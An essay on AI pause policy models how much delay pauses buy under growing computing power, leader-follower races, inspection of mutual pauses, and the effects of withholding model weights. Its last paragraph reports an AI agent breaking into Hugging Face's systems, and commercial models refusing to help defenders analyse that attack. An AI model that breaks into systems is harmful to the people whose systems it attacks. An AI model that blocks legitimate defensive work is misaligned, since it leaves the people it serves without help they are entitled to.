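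By these definitions, Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new system in its own research is a delay in adoption, and Anthropic is the adopter. The wait has informational value only if two weeks of tests could reveal a danger serious enough to change the company's plans.

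## How much delay remains when rivals and computing power keep advancing?

A one-year pause can postpone powerful AI by much less than a year. Companies keep installing chips during the pause, so research goes faster once it resumes. Rivals who never paused may also build powerful AI first. Clancy's model leaves out both problems.

### More chips on the day research resumes

In Gan's scenario for a single company, development takes 18 months at full speed and computing power doubles every six months. Research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so it doubles every year, apart from the help that better AI gives. Suppose the company pauses for $\ell$ months at the start and then gives capability research its usual half of the chips. The final system arrives late by

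$$D=\frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\left[1+\left(e^{\gamma\ell}-1\right)e^{-\gamma T_0}\right]$$

months, where $T_0$ is the normal 18 months and $\gamma$ is the monthly growth of research capacity, $\ln 2/12$ or about 0.058. For a 12-month pause, $e^{\gamma\ell}$ is 2 and $e^{-\gamma T_0}$ is 0.354, so the delay is $\ln(1.354)/0.058$, or 5.2 months. The company resumes with four times as many chips and finishes in 11.2 months what would otherwise have taken 18. The pass-through is 44 percent.

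The table applies the same method to other pauses.

| Length of pause | Delay if it starts at once | Delay if it starts in month 9 | Delay if it starts in month 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.4 months | 3.8 months | 5.2 months |
| 12 months | 5.2 months | 8.1 months | 10.6 months |
| 24 months | 12.5 months | 17.7 months | 21.8 months |

More of the delay from a pause remains if the pause comes late, because less research is left to speed up afterwards. Gan's comparison of early and late pauses leaves out this advantage because Gan assumes that development resumes at its old pace.

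The faster finish also takes time away from safety research. A 12-month pause at the start gives safety researchers 12 more months before development resumes but almost seven fewer afterwards. If they keep their usual share of the chips throughout, the final and most dangerous system gets only 5.2 extra months of safety work. A regulator could restore the full 12 months by limiting capability research to an eighth of the chips after the pause, as in Gan's "replay" plan.

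Even if safety research achieves nothing, a 12-month pause at the start lowers Gan's 75 percent risk by 4.7 percentage points, because the company develops AI faster afterward and spends less time at the dangerous levels. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk. Both results assume that taking a step quickly makes it no more dangerous and that the danger ends when development does. The calculation also assumes that companies buy chips at the same rate during a pause. If they bought fewer because they expected to earn less, the pause would delay AI by more.

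### A follower six months behind

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds a second country to the scenario. It starts six months behind, and it advances both through its own research and by picking up ideas from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower soon has little left to copy and must do the remaining research itself. At constant speeds, the time it needs to catch up is the original lead multiplied by

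$$\frac{(1+u)\ln(1+u)}{u}$$

where $u$ is the initial contribution of copying divided by that of the follower's own research. When $u$ is 4, the result is about 2, so a six-month lead lasts 12 months.

The 12-month figure is a judgment by the AI Futures Project. Gan works backwards from it and infers that copying provides 81 percent of the follower's initial progress, but nobody has measured that share. A follower that copied nothing and had as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. By the same equations, it would finish development in month 19.7. In that case, a 12-month pause by the leader alone would delay the first such system by 1.7 months, and a longer pause would add no further delay.

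The main reply to the fear of falling behind is that a leader can use its lead to work on safety. In Gan's two-country model, if both countries race at full speed, the chance that either causes a catastrophe is 80 percent. If the leader pauses for 12 months and uses the freed chips for safety research, the chance falls to 29 percent and the leader still finishes first. If it uses the chips to serve customers instead, the chance falls only to 71 percent and the follower takes the lead.

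These figures are based on the assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from both programmes, perhaps by intervening against the other country's. If the follower's programme remains dangerous until it finishes too, the leader's pause lowers the total risk only from 99 to 94 percent. That risk depends heavily on whether the follower learns from the leader's safety research, and falls to 47 percent if the follower adopts half of the leader's progress.

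Keeping capabilities research more secret also helps. If ideas spread half as fast, the leader can pause for 15.2 months before the follower overtakes it. The longer pause reduces the risk to 18 percent instead of 29, again assuming that the first to finish ends both dangers. The leader would therefore do best to publish its safety findings and keep its other methods secret, though some findings may be useful for both safety and capabilities.

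### When one side's slowdown raises total risk

Some ways of slowing down make the world less safe when the follower keeps racing. In Gan's scenario, a limit on monthly risk lowers the risk from the leader from 75 to 65 percent but raises total risk from 80 to 97 percent. A rule that allows only older AI in research raises total risk to 87 percent. Both rules slow the leader late in development, when its systems are already dangerous. The follower, whose safety research is only half as productive, then draws close, and for months the world faces two highly dangerous programmes. Minimum shares for safety research and customers spread the delay more evenly and lower total risk to 41 percent.

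If the leader slows down alone, total risk rises when the danger both sides create in the extra months exceeds the danger removed by the leader's extra safety work. The leader can also lose the race to someone less careful. In a hypothetical example, a leading company's system would carry a 10 percent risk, a rival's would carry 20 percent, and the rival has a 10 percent chance of finishing first. The total risk is 11 percent. If a pause lowers the leader's risk to 6 percent but raises the rival's chance of finishing first to 50 percent, the total risk rises to 13 percent.

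In general, the pause raises total risk when

$$(q_1-q_0)(P_R-P_L')>(1-q_0)(P_L-P_L')$$

Here $q_0$ and $q_1$ are the rival's chances of finishing first without and with the pause, $P_R$ is the risk from the rival's system, and $P_L$ and $P_L'$ are the risks from the leader's system without and with the pause. In the example, the pause lowers total risk as long as the rival's chance of finishing first stays below about 36 percent. If the rival's system is no more dangerous than the leader's would be after the pause, losing the lead to the rival doesn't raise the risk.

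### Why developers race anyway

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model of such a race in 2016. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises it, each developer can improve its chance of winning by cutting safety, which encourages the others to do the same. How much safety they cut depends partly on "enmity", a measure of how much a developer dislikes losing. Enmity ranges from 0, where a rival's safe victory is as good as the developer's own, to 1, where it is as bad as a disaster. At 1, the developer has no reason to hold back so that a careful rival can win.

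*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry spends more of them on speed, and artificial general intelligence is more dangerous if it arrives. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect to lose from the result. Mergers or binding commitments improve welfare in some cases.

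*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that fear of coming second can lead every company to launch as if there were no risk, however large the possible catastrophe. In the models of learning, a large irreversible loss was a reason to wait. But if a rival is about to launch a dangerous system anyway, a company that waits faces the same catastrophe and loses the prize as well.

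This depends on each company expecting its rivals to continue. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each keep developing AI until they decide to stop for good. The danger comes only from pushing the frontier further, so it ends when both have stopped. Each firm compares the proportional rise in its profits from further development with the chance of disaster. If another month of development would raise all its future profits by 3 percent and carries a 2 percent risk of disaster, it continues even if its rival has stopped. Once the risk exceeds the gain, it prefers to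 stop as long as its rival stops too.

If each firm immediately sees what the other does, both stop by that point, because the first to stop knows that the other will see it and have no reason to go on. If news of a stop travels too slowly, both firms may race until disaster strikes. With faster news, they do stop, but they go somewhat too far because each would rather stop second. If each firm thinks it too likely that the other will never stop, both race to disaster even if neither is reckless. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care only about profits, so even with perfect information the firms may stop much later than society would want. The firms in their model also stop permanently, which is harder to promise than a one-year pause.

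Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so if a government speeds up because it assumes its rival will, it may cause the rival to do so. Rivals may match restraint for the same reason. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) studies governments that choose between a complete pause and a race with an assumed 15 percent risk of catastrophe. In its model, uncontrolled superintelligence can be worse for a country than domination by its rival, so a country can prefer a pause out of self-interest.

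### A pause by both countries

In Gan's scenario, a mutual 12-month pause lowers total risk to 27 percent, slightly below the 29 percent if the leader pauses alone for the same time. The main advantage of a mutual pause is that it can last longer, because neither country gets ahead. A 24-month pause lowers the risk to 7 percent, and a 36-month pause lowers it to 2.3 percent. But if the follower's danger continues after the leader finishes, a 24-month pause still leaves a 79 percent risk. All these figures assume that neither country cheats.

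Either country could gain by advancing in secret. Gan assigns a value of 2.5 to keeping the agreement, 3.2 to cheating successfully and 1 to an open race, which is what follows if the other side discovers the cheating in time. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance $p$ of timely discovery satisfies

$$3.2(1-p)+p\le2.5$$

or $p\ge0.32$. Inspectors therefore need only about a one-in-three chance of finding a secret programme before it catches up. They have less and less time to find it, though. The gap between the two countries stays the same during the pause, but computing power keeps growing, so a follower that starts cheating after 24 months has 16 times as many chips as at the start and can close the gap faster.

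| Months into the pause | Time a cheating follower needs to catch up | Detection rate needed per month | Agreement still worth its cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.044 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | No |

Each country gains 1.5 from the agreement compared with an open race, so it will pay at most that much for inspections. At Gan's assumed cost, this buys a detection rate of 0.056 a month, which is enough to sustain the agreement through month 18.9. If inspections cost half as much, the agreement can last through month 31.8, close to the end of the planned 36-month pause. If they cost twice as much, the agreement can't begin. If the leader needs two months to restart its own programme, the limit falls from month 18.9 to 10.9. The five-year pause between the United States and China proposed by the AI Futures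 Project would therefore need much cheaper inspections or other safeguards.

Countries can extend the agreement by doing the same safety research and letting each other check it. This makes keeping the agreement safer and therefore more valuable, which moves the limit to month 25.5. An agreement is harder between near equals, and if the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it catches up so quickly that an agreement is impossible at Gan's assumed cost of inspections.

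The 18.9-month figure is much less certain than it looks. Gan says the values of survival and control behind the payoffs are not based on evidence, and the cost of inspections is also an assumption. The payoffs imply a 40 percent risk of catastrophe in a race, whereas the simulation gives 80 percent. With the simulated risks, the leader would fear a race too much to restart after catching the follower cheating, so its threat to restart would not deter cheating at first. An agreement would then be possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent instead of 75 percent, countries gain so little from cooperating that the agreement is worthwhile only through month 0.1.

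Governments may also find a 32 percent chance of detection too low. It makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68 percent of the time. Limiting the chance of successful cheating to 10 percent would require a detection rate of about 0.19 a month even at the start, more than three times the rate the countries would pay for.

However, Gan may overstate how much a cheating follower gains. In his simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still finishes development first, even if it waits the full 36 months before restarting. Cheating therefore helps the follower only if a temporary lead is valuable even without finishing first, for instance because it can use the lead against its rival.

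### Who waits when a company withholds a model?

Withholding a finished model can also delay a danger, but the people who wait longest may be those trying to defend themselves. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares withholding a model with releasing its weights, the numbers set in training that others need to run the model themselves. If the weights aren't released, a state agency or criminal group may steal them, copy the model's behaviour or use a similar foreign model, but a small hospital may have none of these options.

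In the main example, well-resourced attackers need about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute for the company's model, and defenders need 1.43. If the company withholds the model, 61 percent of the attackers and 50 percent of the defenders will have a substitute after a year. Immediate release gives access to the remaining 39 percent of attackers and 50 percent of defenders. If defenders found substitutes faster than attackers, release would instead give access to a larger share of attackers than defenders.

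Release also helps opportunistic attackers, who would never have found a substitute, and nobody can take the weights back afterwards. Commey therefore compares four policies: permanent control, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, immediate release with safeguards, and immediate release with few restrictions. In the example, early access for defenders ranks slightly ahead of immediate release with safeguards, and permanent control ranks third.

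The head start helps only if defenders finish installing their protection before attackers find a substitute. With the example's figures, a head start of 1.72 years gives defenders about a 72 percent chance of finishing first. If defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months, the chance with a one-year head start is 11 percent.

All these rates are illustrative. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, release with safeguards was best in 44 percent and permanent control in 18 percent. Permanent control's share ranged from 8 to 32 percent depending on how widely Commey varied the assumptions. Every case used a discount rate of 35 percent a year, so ongoing harm ten years from now counted at only 3 percent of its full weight. The results are therefore weak evidence for anyone who expects released weights to cause lasting harm.

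Some evidence suggests that withholding a model delays capable rivals only briefly. According to figures from the UK's AI Security Institute that Commey cites, leading open-weight models in July 2026 matched the cybersecurity performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a lag of six to ten months in 2025. Commey warns that these lags don't measure how long a particular attacker would need to get and use a comparable model.

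Safeguards can prevent defenders from using AI models when they most need them. In July 2026, after an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company tried to analyse the attack with commercial models. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands, so the company used a downloadable model on its own computers. One case can't show how often this happens, but during the response the safeguards delayed the defenders without hindering the attacker.
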